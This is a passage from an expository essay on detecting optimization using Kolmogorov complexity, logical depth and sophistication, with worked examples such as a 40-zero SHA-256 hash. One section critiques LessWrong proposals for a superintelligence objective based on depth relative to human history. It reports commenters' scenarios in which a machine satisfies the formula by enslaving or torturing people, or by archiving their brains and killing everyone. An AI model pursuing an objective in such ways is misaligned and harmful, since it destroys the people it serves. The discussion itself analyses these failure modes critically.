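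Altair's draft has a placeholder for an argument that Kolmogorov complexity covers every computable optimization criterion. The inequality supplies that argument, but it subtracts the bits needed to describe a criterion from the bits of optimization measured by it. This subtraction also resolves the paradox. A ranking made up to put one particular 256-bit string first gives that string 256 bits of optimization, but describing the ranking takes about 256 bits, so the difference is about zero.

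### Are optimized things simple?

The test would be of little use if optimizers usually produced complex objects. Dingle and Hutter (2026), in *Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization*, argue that under certain conditions the best solution to a problem has to be simple. Suppose a function f scores every member of a finite set X, such as all strings of n bits. A program can list the members, score them, sort them from best to worst, and print the one with rank r. This means that

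K(x given n) ≤ K(X given n) + K(f given n) + K(r given n) + constant

The program might run for longer than the age of the universe, but K does not depend on running time. A set can also be much simpler than its members. For example, a short program can list all strings of n bits, although most of those strings have no short description. If the scoring function is also simple, the right-hand side is small for the top-ranked member, so the best solution has low complexity.

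If f counts the ones in a string, for example, the best string is all ones. In an example from biology, Dingle and Hutter rank the bonding patterns of an RNA molecule by how many RNA sequences fold into each. The top-ranked pattern has no bonds, which fits their prediction that it would be simple.

This only partly supports Altair's test, because the result applies to extreme ranks and most optimizers stop at something good enough. The hash string is one of about 2^216 that do at least as well, so stating its rank takes up to 216 bits. This again saves only 40 bits, and only for someone who knows the hash function.

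The argument also applies to the worst solutions. The string with the fewest ones is all zeros, which is as simple as the best string. In a set of 2^n strings, the last rank is as easy to state as the first. Low complexity can therefore suggest that an object is extreme in some respect, but it does not show whether anything was pushing toward that extreme or away from it.

The argument also does not cover problems that are themselves complex. Dingle and Hutter consider a function that rewards closeness to a random n-bit string z. The best solution is z itself, which has a complexity of about n bits. They also discuss matching people to jobs using a table of random scores for how well each person suits each job. For 100 people and 100 jobs, describing the best match typically takes about as many bits as describing a random one, which is log2(100!), or about 525. An observer who had the table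 could recognize the best match, just as an observer who knows SHA-256 can recognize the hash string. Dingle and Hutter expect complex problems to be even more relevant in biology and ecology than in physics. That limits the test where people would most like to use it, since the "problem" that an organism solves includes its whole environment.

Altair offers a reason to expect simple targets anyway. If an optimizer stores its ordering inside itself, and the optimizer is only part of the system it is changing, the ordering has to be much smaller than a description of the whole system. This argument is persuasive if the observer can see the whole system, but less so if the observer sees only a finished object, which is often much smaller than its maker.

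Thirty books on a shelf can stand in 30! different orders, so a random order takes about 108 bits to describe. If the owner has arranged them alphabetically, a visitor can describe the order in a few words, but an order by date of purchase looks random to a visitor who doesn't know the dates. In both cases the owner chose one order out of 30! and can easily remember it. Sorting by date could even have raised the complexity of the order, if the books started out in alphabetical order.

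The simplicity of an optimized object may not reveal what it was optimized for. In *Optima and Simplicity in Nature*, Dingle (2022) argues that two simple goals are far more likely than two random ones to share a best solution. Two random scoring functions on n-bit strings have the same best string with probability 2^-n. If both functions are simple, their best strings are among the few simple ones, so a match is much more likely, although the chance may still be low. In simplified models of protein folding, for instance, the shapes that the most sequences fold into are also the fastest to fold and the most stable when heated.

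The estimate is rough, because it treats all the simple strings as equally likely winners. Dingle acknowledges that reversing the sign of a function gives another simple function with the opposite preferences. But the point is still a useful warning to observers. An object that is the best possible for one simple purpose may also be the best possible for several others, and its maker may have had any of these purposes in mind, or none.

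### Patterns without an optimizer

Even when the test clearly rejects the baseline, the short program that accounts for the object need not describe an optimizer.

A typical record of 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time can be described in about 470 bits, so its deficiency relative to a fair coin is more than 500 bits. A fair coin would produce a deficiency that large less than once in 2^500 attempts, but a biased coin is enough to explain it. The deficiency disappears relative to a baseline with the right bias. *Irreversibility and randomness* (2025) points out more generally that randomness in this sense is always relative to a probability measure, whose form is an assumption.

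Ice is a physical example. Its molecules sit in a regular lattice, so its state takes fewer bits to describe than that of the same amount of liquid water. Ebtekar and Hutter explain that, for most states, Kolmogorov complexity is close to thermodynamic entropy, with one bit equal to 9.57 × 10^-24 joules per kelvin. A gram of water loses about 1.2 joules per kelvin of entropy when it freezes, or roughly 1.3 × 10^23 bits. Cold surroundings are enough to cause this, without anyone aiming to make ice.

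Freezing could itself be considered a kind of optimization. Dovetail tends to accept that any system with an attractor, a set of states that it settles into from many starting points, is an optimizer, and treats agents as the more interesting class. On that view, the ice is evidence of an optimizer, but this shows little more than that water settles into a particular state when it is cold. Anyone who wants to infer design, in biology or elsewhere, has to rule out causes like freezing as well as chance.

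### Complexity cannot fall everywhere

Altair's draft also goes beyond a test and suggests what optimization is. It says there is almost always a sense in which optimization is objectively occurring, which is that the state is becoming easier to describe. If this is right, an observer could identify optimization by watching K fall, without knowing the goal.

The proposal fails for a closed system whose laws are deterministic and reversible, if K measures the state of the whole system. Let x be the starting state, and let f be the rule that turns each starting state into the corresponding final state. One way to output the final state is to run the shortest program for x and then apply f:

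K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + constant

Because the laws are reversible, no two starting states lead to the same final state. A program that has f(x) can therefore recover x by trying f on every possible state until one of them gives the right answer. This gives the inequality in the other direction:

K(x) ≤ K(f(x)) + K(f) + constant

So K can rise or fall by at most K(f) plus a constant. If the same law g acts for t steps, we can describe f by describing g and t. Physicists can write down the basic laws briefly, and t adds very little. Ebtekar and Hutter measure time in Planck units, of which there are about 10^43 in a second. The universe is less than 2^203 units old, and any whole number up to that size takes fewer than 219 bits to describe.

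By contrast, freezing reduces the water's complexity by 10^23 bits. A few hundred bits for the elapsed time, plus a short description of the laws, cannot account for that drop. If the water and its surroundings started out unrelated, the surroundings must have gained at least nearly as much complexity as the water lost.

Janzing, Chaves and Schölkopf (2015), in *Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law in thermodynamics*, add the assumption that the starting state contains no information about the law that acts on it. They reach the stricter conclusion that K cannot fall at all, apart from the usual constant. Once the law is known, each state determines the other, so the two states are equally complex given the law. By assumption, knowing the law doesn't shorten the description of the starting state, and it can't lengthen the description of the final state. The final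 state must therefore be at least as complex as the starting state.

They see this as a version of the second law of thermodynamics, which holds that the entropy of an isolated system tends to increase. Ebtekar and Hutter object that K can't rise much under a simple deterministic law either. A gas that starts in one corner of a box and spreads out under such a law may look completely disordered, but it can be described briefly by its starting state, the law and the elapsed time, just as the digits of pi look random but can be generated by a short program. They argue that entropy can rise substantially only if the dynamics include randomness, which in classical physics comes from describing states only to limited precision.

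Adding randomness doesn't fix Altair's proposal. Ebtekar and Hutter prove that in a closed system with random dynamics of this kind, entropy can rise a great deal but very rarely falls by much. Apart from a constant, the chance that it falls by *a* bits more than the allowance for elapsed time is at most about 2^-*a*.

K can still fall in part of a system. Ebtekar and Hutter illustrate this with Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that tidies a physical system by using information about it. The demon starts with a blank memory, which we can write as 0, and the system is in a complex state x. First the demon copies the state into its memory, and then it uses the copy to reset the system:

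(0, x) → (x, x) → (x, 0)

The combined complexity of the system and the demon's memory stays at about K(x) throughout. The system has become simple, but the memory now holds all the information that was in it. The demon can't also erase its memory by a simple reversible rule, because many different values of x would then lead to the same final state.

The same constraint applies to the room-tidying robot. The room may become simpler, but the complexity it loses has to go into the robot's memory, its battery and the warm air around it. Altair's proposal could therefore apply to the room, but not to the room together with everything it interacts with. Someone has to choose the boundary, and K would also fall inside a boundary drawn around a freezing pond.

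An observer who has only the finished object can't tell whether K fell, because that would require a description of the same matter before the process began. The observer can only compare the object with what the baseline would probably have produced, as randomness deficiency does.

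## Measuring how much computation an object contains: logical depth

Randomness deficiency compares the lengths of two descriptions of an object and ignores how long a computer needs to produce the object from the shorter one. A million zeros and the first million binary digits of pi both have large deficiencies relative to coin tosses, but a computer can print the zeros right away and has to calculate the digits of pi. Logical depth measures this computing time. Bennett, a physicist at IBM, takes it as evidence of how long the object's history was.

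*Measuring complexity* (2019) applies logical depth to the structure of a molecule. One program could contain a long table of nuclear and electron densities and print it. A much shorter program could work out the structure from quantum mechanics, but it would take a long time to run. If the shorter program is the more plausible explanation, a long calculation is part of the structure's most plausible history.

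### Depth at a significance level

The simplest definition of an object's depth is the running time of its shortest program. Semenov and colleagues recount that Bennett rejected this definition because a much faster program may be only a few bits longer. Suppose the shortest program for some string has 1,000 bits and runs for a year, while a program of 1,003 bits prints the string in a second. The string's depth would be a year, but on a slightly different universal machine the slow program might need 5 more bits, and the depth would fall to a second. Even on the original machine, the evidence that the string came from the year-long computation is weak, because random typing would produce the slow program only eight times as often as the fast one.

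The remedy is to allow a few extra bits:

depth of x at level c = min { running time of p : U(p) = x and length of p ≤ K(x) + c }

The number c is the significance level. In the example, the depth is a year for c = 0, 1 or 2, and a second from c = 3 onwards. If a string has depth d at level c, every program that produces it in fewer than d steps is more than c bits longer than the shortest one, so a random typist would type any such program less than 2^-c times as often as the shortest. Depth measures how much history there was, and c measures how strong the evidence for it is, like effect size and significance in statistics. Depth can only stay the same or fall as c rises, so a full answer gives the depth at each value of c.

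This definition still mishandles one case. A string might have 1,024 fast programs, each 10 bits longer than its shortest program, which is slow. Together the fast programs have as much algorithmic probability as the slow one, so a quick origin is just as plausible. But at level 9 the definition ignores all of them. In Bennett's final version, restated in *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, an object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that computes it in fewer than d steps can be compressed by at least s bits. Most of the 1,024 fast programs are barely compressible, because it takes 10 bits to specify which one you have. The string is therefore shallow under this version. *Algorithmic statistics* (2016), a survey of the field, quotes another reason Bennett gave for the final version, which is that it seems to give a stronger form of the slow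 growth law described below.

The two versions agree for most purposes. Under both, a string of n zeros is shallow, and so is a typical record of n coin tosses, because the shortest program for each (a tiny loop for the zeros, a plain "print" instruction for the tosses) takes only about n steps. Bennett (2018), in *Occam’s Razor, Boltzmann’s Brain and Wigner’s Friend*, adds a string that alternates zeros with random bits, which is about half as complex as coin tosses and just as shallow. Strings of low, middling and high Kolmogorov complexity can therefore all be shallow, so depth measures something different from complexity.

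Good examples of deep strings are harder to find. Cosma Shalizi's *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science* uses the second quadrillion digits of pi, which take considerably longer to calculate than to read from a list. But known methods calculate n digits in roughly n(log n)^3 steps, so pi is deeper than a random string of the same length only by a factor that grows very slowly. Peter Grassberger's *Randomness, Information, and Complexity* (2012) gives a more convincing candidate, the successive states of the central cell in a cellular automaton, which is a row of cells that repeatedly update by a simple rule. Simulating N steps takes about N^2 operations, or a trillion for a million bits. If there is no shortcut, those million bits are a million times deeper than a random string of the same length.

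### The slow growth law

Depth can support conclusions about an object's origin because it can't increase quickly. No fast deterministic process can make a deep object out of shallow ones, and a fast process that uses randomness has only a small chance of doing so. Bennett named this the slow growth law.

The reasoning is short if we use the final version of the definition. Let x be a shallow string. Some program p produces it in d steps, and p is compressible by at most c bits. Now let a process f turn x into y in t steps. The combined program "run p, then apply f" produces y in about d + t steps. Anyone who has the combined program can read p off it, so a very short description of the whole would also be a very short description of p, and p doesn't have one. The combined program is therefore compressible by little more than c bits plus the length of f, which means

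depth of y at level (c + length of f + constant) ≤ d + t, approximately

If the process also uses coin tosses, the combined program has to list them. Even when p is known, the chance that the tosses can be compressed by s bits or more is less than about 2^-s. So if s is added to the significance level, the same bound holds except with a probability of about 2^-s.

Suppose an observer finds an object with a depth of 10^15 steps at level 200. Its raw materials were shallow, and c, the length of f and the constant add up to 100 bits. A process that ran for only a million steps would produce an object this deep with a probability of about 2^-100, so the observer can be nearly certain that the object wasn't made quickly from shallow ingredients.

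The steps in this argument are those a single computer would take, one after another. A million machines working in parallel could finish in a millionth of the time, so depth sets a minimum on the total computation but not on the years it takes.

Bennett illustrates the slow growth law with a flask of sterile nutrient solution. The second law of thermodynamics allows the contents to turn into a culture of bacteria, because free energy would fall. The slow growth law makes this improbable, because depth would rise sharply. Adding one live bacterium hardly changes the flask's free energy but greatly increases its depth. As the bacterium multiplies, the free energy drops a great deal and the depth barely changes.

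The law doesn't work in reverse, because a shallow object may have had a long history. Bennett describes a reversible cellular automaton that starts from a nearly regular pattern. The depth of its state rises with running time at first, but the state typically becomes shallow again after an exponentially long time, comparable to the time such a system takes to return close to its starting state. A program that retraced the true history would have to specify how many steps to run, and for a state of n bits this number is about n bits long. Printing the state directly takes no more bits than that, so the true history is no longer the better explanation.

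### The depth of the hash string

We can calculate almost exactly the depth of the 256-bit string whose hash begins with 40 zeros if we treat SHA-256 as known and ignore the few fixed instructions that every program for the string would need.

The fastest program stores all 256 bits and prints them. A shorter one stores only the first 256 - j bits and tries possible endings until it finds a string whose hash begins with 40 zeros. This saves j bits and takes up to 2^j trials. Omitting more than 40 bits gains nothing, because several endings would then qualify and the program would need extra bits to identify the right one. The shortest description therefore has about 216 bits, which matches the figure obtained earlier from the list of qualifying strings.

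At significance level c, a program may have 216 + c bits, which leaves 40 - c bits to recover by search. The depth is about 2^(40-c) trials:

| Significance level c | Bits recovered by search | Trials | Time at a billion hashes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 10 | 30 | 1.1 billion | 1 second |
| 20 | 20 | 1 million | 1 millisecond |
| 30 | 10 | 1,024 | 1 microsecond |
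| 40 | 0 | 1 | 1 nanosecond |

The top row matches the 1.1 trillion tries we estimated earlier from the ranking and the baseline. Each further bit of significance halves the depth, and at 40 bits no depth remains. In this example, the object is deep only at significance levels below its number of bits of optimization.

Deep strings don't follow this rule in general. Any string can be printed outright, so no string can be deep at a level much above its randomness deficiency relative to coin tossing. The hash string is unusual because its deficiency equals its bits of optimization and random trial is the best known way to find it. If the goal is to have as many ones as possible, a string of 256 ones also has 256 bits of optimization, but it is shallow at every level.

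The search programs establish only that the depth is at most the figures in the table. It is that great only if no other program of the same length is much faster, which assumes that SHA-256 has no shortcut. If someone found a quick formula that turned each number from 1 to 2^216 into a different qualifying string, the hash string would become shallow at every level but still have 40 bits of optimization. Bennett acknowledges a general version of this gap. In 2012 nobody could prove that any particular system generated depth more than polynomial in the memory it used, because nobody had settled whether problems that need little memory can always be solved in reasonable time.

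Cutting off the last 40 bits leaves 216 ordinary coin tosses, which are therefore shallow, even though they nearly determine the missing bits. Given these 216 bits, the search program would run a trillion trials. Bennett calls an object "ambitious" if it causes a computer to start a long computation that eventually halts, and notes that such an object contains no evidence that anyone has done the computation. In this example, attaching the correct last 40 bits provides that evidence.

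Damage weakens the evidence gradually. If one of the 256 bits flips at random, the hash changes completely, but a program can still search for the original string and then flip the right bit, which takes 8 bits to specify. The damaged string is deep up to about level 32. After seven random flips, specifying their positions takes about 44 bits, more than the search saves, so the string is no longer deep.

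More strings from the same source have the opposite effect. With 1,000 of them, c extra bits are best spread evenly, which leaves 1,000 × 2^(40 - c/1000) trials. At c = 10,000 that is still about a trillion trials. The batch saves 40,000 bits, so an observer who needs 4,000 bits to specify SHA-256 loses only a tenth of the saving. The batch is therefore deep for that observer too, although a single string would not be.

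### Deep without a goal, shallow with one

An object can be deep even if the computation that produced it had no purpose. A cellular automaton left to run may produce a deep pattern that nothing was aiming at. Depth also persists after an object stops functioning. *Defining Complexity*, a commentary on one of Bennett's papers, highlights his remark that a dead human body is still complex although it no longer works. An observer who measured only depth could hardly distinguish the body from a living person.

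A successful optimizer can also leave a shallow result. A good thermostat produces a temperature record that reads 20 degrees all year, and the better the thermostat works, the shallower the record becomes. The thermostat is presumably deep, because any plausible account of its origin includes the evolution of the people who built it. But someone who has only the record has no evidence of that depth.

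Depth is most closely tied to goals in puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Writing in 2012, Bennett mentions the recently found four-colourings of 17-by-17 and 18-by-18 grids, in which no rectangle has the same colour at all four corners. Depth alone would not reveal this rule, but a person who notices that a grid obeys it has found a likely target, and the colouring's depth then indicates how much work it took to reach that target.

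An object that took a great deal of work to produce need not have been designed. Paul Nelson of the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design, proposed "ontogenetic depth", a measure whose name resembles logical depth. He wanted to count the cell divisions and differentiations between an egg and an adult able to reproduce, and argued that natural selection couldn't build the developmental machinery behind them because it acts only on reproductive output. Shalizi's critical post, *Creationism and Stupid Complexity Measures Make a bête noire with Two Backs* (2004), points out that researchers routinely evolve neural networks from developmental rules while selecting only for how well the finished network performs. Nelson's measure also has no fixed way to weigh a division against a differentiation, and it favours large animals. Bennett's depth has neither defect, but it wouldn't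 support Nelson's conclusion either, because the slow growth law rules out only a fast origin, and evolution was slow.

Copying causes a different difficulty, because the maker of a deep object need not have done the computation behind it. Once one deep object exists, a machine can make a million more with almost no further computation, and the whole collection is barely deeper than the first object, as in Bennett's flask. A photocopier, for example, can produce a deep page in a second because it starts with one.

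To find out what a particular maker contributed, an observer would measure depth relative to what the maker started with. Bennett defines y as deep relative to x if all the near-shortest programs that compute y from x are slow. For example, a copy is shallow relative to its original, while a completed hash string is deep relative to its first 216 bits.

Two shallow strings can still be deep relative to each other. Suppose someone scrambles a deep string with coin tosses, as in the earlier example of the meaningful text. The scrambled string and the record of the tosses both look random and are shallow, but each is deep relative to the other because together they give back the deep string.

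### Depth relative to human history

A LessWrong post, *Use logical depth relative to human history as objective function for superintelligence*, tried to turn relative depth into a goal. Its author had heard a talk by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and wondered what one would want an all-powerful machine to optimize. Let h be a description of humanity when the machine is switched on, and u a description of the universe at some later time. The proposal was to maximize

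D(u/h) / D(u)

where D(u) is the depth of u and D(u/h) is its depth relative to h. The author hoped that this would favour futures that build on what biological and cultural evolution had already computed, such as human DNA, psychology and political institutions. A machine that wiped people out and ran some unrelated calculation would raise D(u) and so lower its score.

A commenter, Manfred, replied by describing a dystopia in which people serve as the parts of a giant computer. The author answered that the depth of the computer's output wouldn't depend on the parts being human, and contrasted the dystopia with a world in which everybody makes art about the human condition. Manfred saw no reason to expect a factory of enslaved people and a happy school to differ predictably in depth relative to fundamental physics, because the factory seems simple only when described at a higher level, as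 workers following instructions. Another commenter noted that the formula gives no reason to prefer a future in which you don't stub your toe a minute from now, and worried that a machine might torture people if pain made them think harder.

These objections seem decisive, and they apply to detection as well as ethics. The factory and the school are both full of goal-directed activity, but measuring their depth would not show what the goals were or whose they were.

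The formula itself also has a flaw. D(u/h) was expected to stay below D(u), but the example of the two random-looking strings shows that it can be far larger. A description of humanity contains plenty of random detail, and a machine could use some of it to scramble a deep string. The resulting universe would look like noise to anyone without the description but be extremely deep given the description, so it would get an excellent score even if it contained no people. Manfred made much the same point with a story about a spy who encrypts a deep message, whose depth an enemy spy can't detect without the key.

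The author changed the formula several times in the discussion and settled on a difference in a second post, *Depth-based supercontroller objectives, take 2*:

g(u) = D(u) - D(u/h)

This formula gives a high score to futures that would be much harder to compute without human history. But u can be computed by first computing h and then going from h to u, so D(u) is at most roughly D(h) + D(u/h), and g(u) can't be much more than D(h). A universe that contained little except a complete archive of humanity would come close to that maximum. A commenter on the first post had asked why the machine wouldn't scan everyone's brain, lock the data in a vault and kill every living person, and under the second formula it would have little reason not to. A reader of the second post added that human brains are inefficient computers, so the shortest computational route to almost any future would probably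 bypass them.

### Shalizi's criticism

In *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science*, Shalizi calls logical depth clever and appealing but raises two objections. As far as anyone knows, nature doesn't produce data by running the shortest program that outputs the data, and the running time of that program has no known physical significance. Shalizi accepts that one can regard any physical process as a computation, but says this computation generally looks nothing like the shortest program.

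This is a fair criticism of some ways of arguing for depth. Grassberger, for example, writes that when we find a complex pattern of unknown origin, it is reasonable to assume that essentially the shortest possible program generated it. Taken literally, that is false even for the hash string. Its maker tossed 256 new coins for every attempt, rather than starting with 216 bits and running through the possible endings.

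Bennett's argument doesn't require that assumption. In Bennett's version of Occam's razor, the most economical hypothesis about an object is the best, even if it takes many steps to get from the hypothesis to the object. The argument requires only that every quick explanation contain many ad hoc assumptions. Someone who suggests that the hash string came from a single set of coin tosses has to accept a coincidence with a probability of 2^-40. The string's real history involved about as much work as its shortest program, though the two weren't the same.

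This answers the objection when depth is used to rule out quick origins. It works less well for treating running time as a physical quantity, because the number of steps depends on the type of machine. A large quantum computer using Grover's search algorithm could find a 40-zero hash in about a million steps instead of a trillion. The argument also assumes that each extra bit halves a hypothesis's credibility. This is a rule for weighing explanations, and nobody has measured it in nature.

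Bennett points out another exception, which is that a thermal fluctuation could produce a deep structure by chance. One example is a "Boltzmann brain", a functioning brain that forms complete with false memories. Such a fluctuation is extremely unlikely on any one occasion, but a universe that stayed in equilibrium for long enough would produce many more false histories than true ones. According to Bennett, the inhabitants of any universe that will eventually reach equilibrium therefore have to assume that they live unusually early in its history, and observation can't support that assumption.

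Shalizi's second objection, which he considers perhaps more decisive, is that no procedure finds the shortest program. In *Quantitative Complexity Measures* (2010), he calls depth "still completely uncomputable" and says the same of sophistication, which a theorem shows is closely related to depth. Later variants such as computational depth, which compares description lengths with and without a time limit, are meant to be easier to estimate.

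According to Bennett, one can in principle prove that an object is deep by going through every program that produces it quickly and finding a shorter description of each, though this takes exponential effort. Proving that an object is shallow would require showing that some fast program has no shorter description, which Chaitin's theorem generally rules out for long programs. An observer may therefore be able to confirm that an object has a long history but can't rule one out.

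To judge whether an object is deep, it helps more to know the process that produced it than to study the object itself. One can prove that coin tossing nearly always produces random records, but not that any particular long record is random. Bennett argues that one can similarly show that certain random processes produce deep objects, provided that cryptographically strong pseudorandom functions exist. Someone who watched such a process could be confident that its products were deep without measuring the depth of any of them.

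## Measuring how much structure an object contains: sophistication

Logical depth measures how long a computer needs to unpack an object's short descriptions, while sophistication measures how much of such a description states the object's structure rather than its random detail. In *The problem of Sophistication*, Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans illustrate the idea with television pictures. Few people would watch a repeating pattern or white noise for long. They watch things that are only partly predictable, such as faces, landscapes and plot twists. If optimizers left more of this structure in their outputs than other processes do, measuring it would help an observer detect them.

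### Splitting a description in two

Any finite set S that contains a string x gives a way to describe x in two parts. You first describe S, which serves as a model of x, and then give the position of x on the list of members. If S has |S| members, the position takes about log2 |S| bits, so

K(x) ≤ K(S) + log2 |S| + constant

Here K(S) is the length of the shortest program that prints every member of S and then halts.

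Kolmogorov presented this trade-off in talks in 1973 and 1974. The "structure function" of x gives the size of the smallest model available for each budget of i bits:

h(i) = min { log2 |S| : S contains x and K(S) ≤ i }

If the model can use almost no bits, the best model of an n-bit string x is usually the set of all n-bit strings, and giving x's position in that set takes n bits. Allowing more bits for the model allows a smaller set. One can always cut a set into 2^k equal pieces and name the piece that contains x, which adds k bits to the model and removes k bits from the position. A longer model therefore need not lengthen the whole description, apart from small terms. The total can't fall below K(x), and once it reaches K(x), allowing more bits for the model only moves random detail from the position into the model.

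The sophistication of x is the smallest budget at which the total comes within c bits of K(x):

soph_c(x) = min { K(S) : S contains x and K(S) + log2 |S| ≤ K(x) + c }

The significance level c plays the same role as in logical depth. Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014) use this set-based definition in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*. Koppel's original version used computable functions instead of sets, so a description consisted of a function and an input to it. Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues (2013), in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth*, compare the versions based on sets, functions and probability distributions. For a string of n bits, the three versions agree to within a multiple of log n, provided c can shift by a similar amount.

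The definition has to require that the program for S halts, because otherwise S could always be the set of all strings with complexity at most K(x). A program can list these strings by running all short programs in parallel, but it can never stop, because another string might still turn up. This program contains little more than the number K(x), so every string would have almost no sophistication.

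### From a million zeros to the hash string

The best model for a million zeros is the set that contains only that string, and its description is hardly longer than the number 1,000,000. For a typical record of a million coin tosses, the best model is the set of all million-bit strings, which is just as easy to describe. Both strings therefore have very low sophistication, although one has almost no Kolmogorov complexity and the other has nearly the maximum. A string of random bits followed by an equal number of zeros also has low sophistication. Its model is the set of all strings of that length whose second half is zeros, which again has a short description.

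To calculate the sophistication of the 256-bit string whose hash begins with 40 zeros, suppose again that the observer knows SHA-256 and the string's length. Let t be the number of bits needed to state the target, "the hash begins with 40 zeros". t is perhaps 10, since the statement mostly has to specify the number 40. The calculation of depth left out these few bits, but here they are the quantity of interest.

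| Model | Bits to describe the model | Bits to pick out the string | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The string by itself | t + 216 | 0 | t + 216 |
| Strings with the same first 100 bits and a hash that begins with 40 zeros | t + 100 | 116 | t + 216 |
| Strings with a hash that begins with 40 zeros | t | 216 | t + 216 |
| All 256-bit strings | 0 | 256 | 256 |

All the models that use the hash give the same total. The simplest of them is the set of all strings whose hash begins with 40 zeros, so the sophistication of the hash string is t, or about 10 bits. When c is 30 or more, the set of all 256-bit strings also qualifies, and the sophistication drops to almost zero.

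In this example, sophistication is the length of the target's description, which doesn't depend on how hard the target was to hit. Finding a hash that begins with 60 zeros would take about a million times as many tries as finding one that begins with 40, but the two targets' descriptions are equally long. Someone could also write down 40 zeros and toss a coin for each of the other 216 bits. The resulting string has 40 bits of optimization relative to coin tossing, because only a fraction 2^-40 of all strings start with 40 zeros. Its sophistication is about the same as that of the 40-zero hash, even though the hash took a trillion tries and this string took one.

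For an observer who needs 4,000 bits to define SHA-256, the best model of a single hash string is the set of all 256-bit strings, so the sophistication is close to zero. With 1,000 strings from the same source, including the definition in the model shortens the total description. At low values of c, the sophistication of the batch is about 4,000 bits, and it would stay there if the batch grew to a million strings. This figure is fragile, although it looks like a promising measure of how complicated the maker's goal was.

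### Sophisticated strings exist, but chance hardly ever makes them

Highly sophisticated strings exist. Programs of fewer than 400 bits can print fewer than 2^400 different sets. Those sets with at most 2^599 members together contain fewer than 2^999 strings, so they leave out more than half of all 1,000-bit strings. Let u be the first 1,000-bit string, in alphabetical order, that none of these sets contains.

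The string u has a description of only about 400 bits, which identifies the longest-running program among those that are shorter than 400 bits and eventually halt. By the time that program finishes, all the others have halted too, so it is then possible to list all the sets and find u. But no set with a description of fewer than 400 bits is a good model for u. The small ones don't contain it, and in any larger set its position takes at least 599 bits, about 200 more than the description of u. At any significance level well below 200, almost all of that description is therefore structure. This is a version of a proof in *Algorithmic statistics*, and *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* strengthens the result to n-bit strings whose only good models are nearly n bits long.

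No one can prove that a particular string's sophistication exceeds a certain fixed threshold. The set used to describe x can always consist of x alone, so the sophistication of x never exceeds K(x) by more than a constant. A proof that x is highly sophisticated would therefore also prove that K(x) is high, and Chaitin's theorem rules out such a proof beyond some threshold. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) gives this as the reason concrete examples of highly sophisticated strings are so hard to find.

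Aaronson and colleagues argue that nobody should expect to come across a highly sophisticated object by chance either. The argument is easier to follow with a variant of the definition. *Sophistication as Randomness Deficiency* (Mota, Aaronson and colleagues, 2013) uses the simplest set in which x is a typical member, meaning that x's randomness deficiency relative to the set is at most c. This set is the simplest baseline under which x would not be surprising. A theorem by Nikolay Vereshchagin and Paul Vitányi shows that the two definitions agree apart from small terms.

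Let P be a short program that tosses coins while it runs and always halts with an n-bit output. Someone with unlimited time could run P on every possible sequence of tosses to calculate the probability of each output. They could then sort the outputs into bands, where band k contains those with probability between 2^-k and 2^-(k-1). If a single run of P outputs x, we take the band that contains x as the model S.

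This model has a short description because P, n and k determine it. The number k is almost certainly below 2n, since all outputs less probable than 2^-2n together have probability below 2^-n. Stating n and k therefore takes only a small multiple of log n bits.

The string x is also very probably typical of S. As with any baseline, a randomness deficiency of more than c bits is rare, and at most one in 2^c members of S can have one. Since all members of the band are equally likely to within a factor of 2, the chance that x is one of these exceptions is less than 2 × 2^-c. At c = 20 it is below 1 in 500,000. The sophistication of the output is therefore almost always at most

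length of P + a small multiple of log n

Suppose P simulates 1,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time. All records with the same number of heads are equally likely. If a run gives 903 heads, the set of all records with 903 heads is a suitable model, and stating the number of heads takes about 10 bits. Describing the record takes about 470 bits in total, and nearly all of them are used to identify it within the set.

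If P may run forever on some sequences of tosses, nobody can calculate the probabilities, so this proof fails. *Algorithmic statistics* gives another one. For any randomized algorithm, the probability of an n-bit output with no good model simpler than *a* bits is at most about 2^-*a* times some power of n. The explanation goes back to Leonid Levin. Every such string contains at least about *a* bits of information about which programs halt, and a random process is very unlikely to produce information about anything fixed in advance. For any fixed string v,

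P(K(x) - K(x given v) ≥ d) ≤ 2^-d, up to a constant factor

A random process is therefore about as unlikely to produce d bits of information about v as it is to guess d coin tosses.

### The products of an evolved optimizer

This argument applies even to an object made by an optimizer, which doesn't work at random, because it covers the whole process that led to the object, including whatever produced the optimizer. *Simplicity and Complexity* (Gell-Mann, 2001) describes the history of the universe as the joint result of simple laws and "an inconceivably long string of chance events". If that is right, and if a computer can simulate physics to any desired accuracy, the universe behaves like a short program that takes coin tosses as input. *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication* (Bédard, 2020) makes the same assumption about simulating physical processes.

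A bridge is then part of the output of that program. Picking it out requires a location and a time, which take fewer than 1,000 bits to specify for anything in the observable universe. *Algorithmic statistics* shows that an operation like this, which always finishes, can raise sophistication by little more than the length of its description. The bridge's sophistication is therefore almost certainly no more than the length of the laws of physics plus about 1,000 bits. The same limit holds for the engineer who designed it and for any machine the engineer might build. The engineer's goals are also products of simple laws and chance, though elaborate goals may well lead to something whose structure looks elaborate.

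For a genome, the model is a set of outcomes that evolution could have reached with about the same probability. Features that nearly all these outcomes share, such as parts that work together well enough to keep an organism alive, follow from the laws and add nothing to the length of the model. Everything peculiar to one lineage is specified by the genome's position within the set, which the measure also leaves out.

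The two-part description counts frozen accidents, which are chance events that left lasting regularities, as noise. Gell-Mann's example is that living things use right-handed sugars and left-handed amino acids, apparently because very early forms of life happened to. Natural selection may have preserved such an accident for billions of years, but the two-part description treats it the same way as a recent, harmless copying error. This is a serious defect for an observer looking for traces of selection.

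Aaronson and colleagues conclude that sophistication is irrelevant to physical systems such as the mixing coffee and cream they simulate, because the sophistication of these systems never becomes large. Their argument fails for versions of sophistication that limit running time.

### The Busy Beaver scale

Antunes and colleagues prove that sophistication, which counts bits, is nearly the same as logical depth, which counts steps, once one converts the steps into bits in a suitable way.

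The conversion uses the Busy Beaver function. BB(n) is the longest running time of any program of at most n bits that eventually halts. It grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. In a related version that counts the internal states of a simple machine instead of bits, the longest run for five states is 47,176,870 steps. For six states, the longest known run has too many steps to write out in decimal notation.

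The inverse function turns a number of steps back into a program length:

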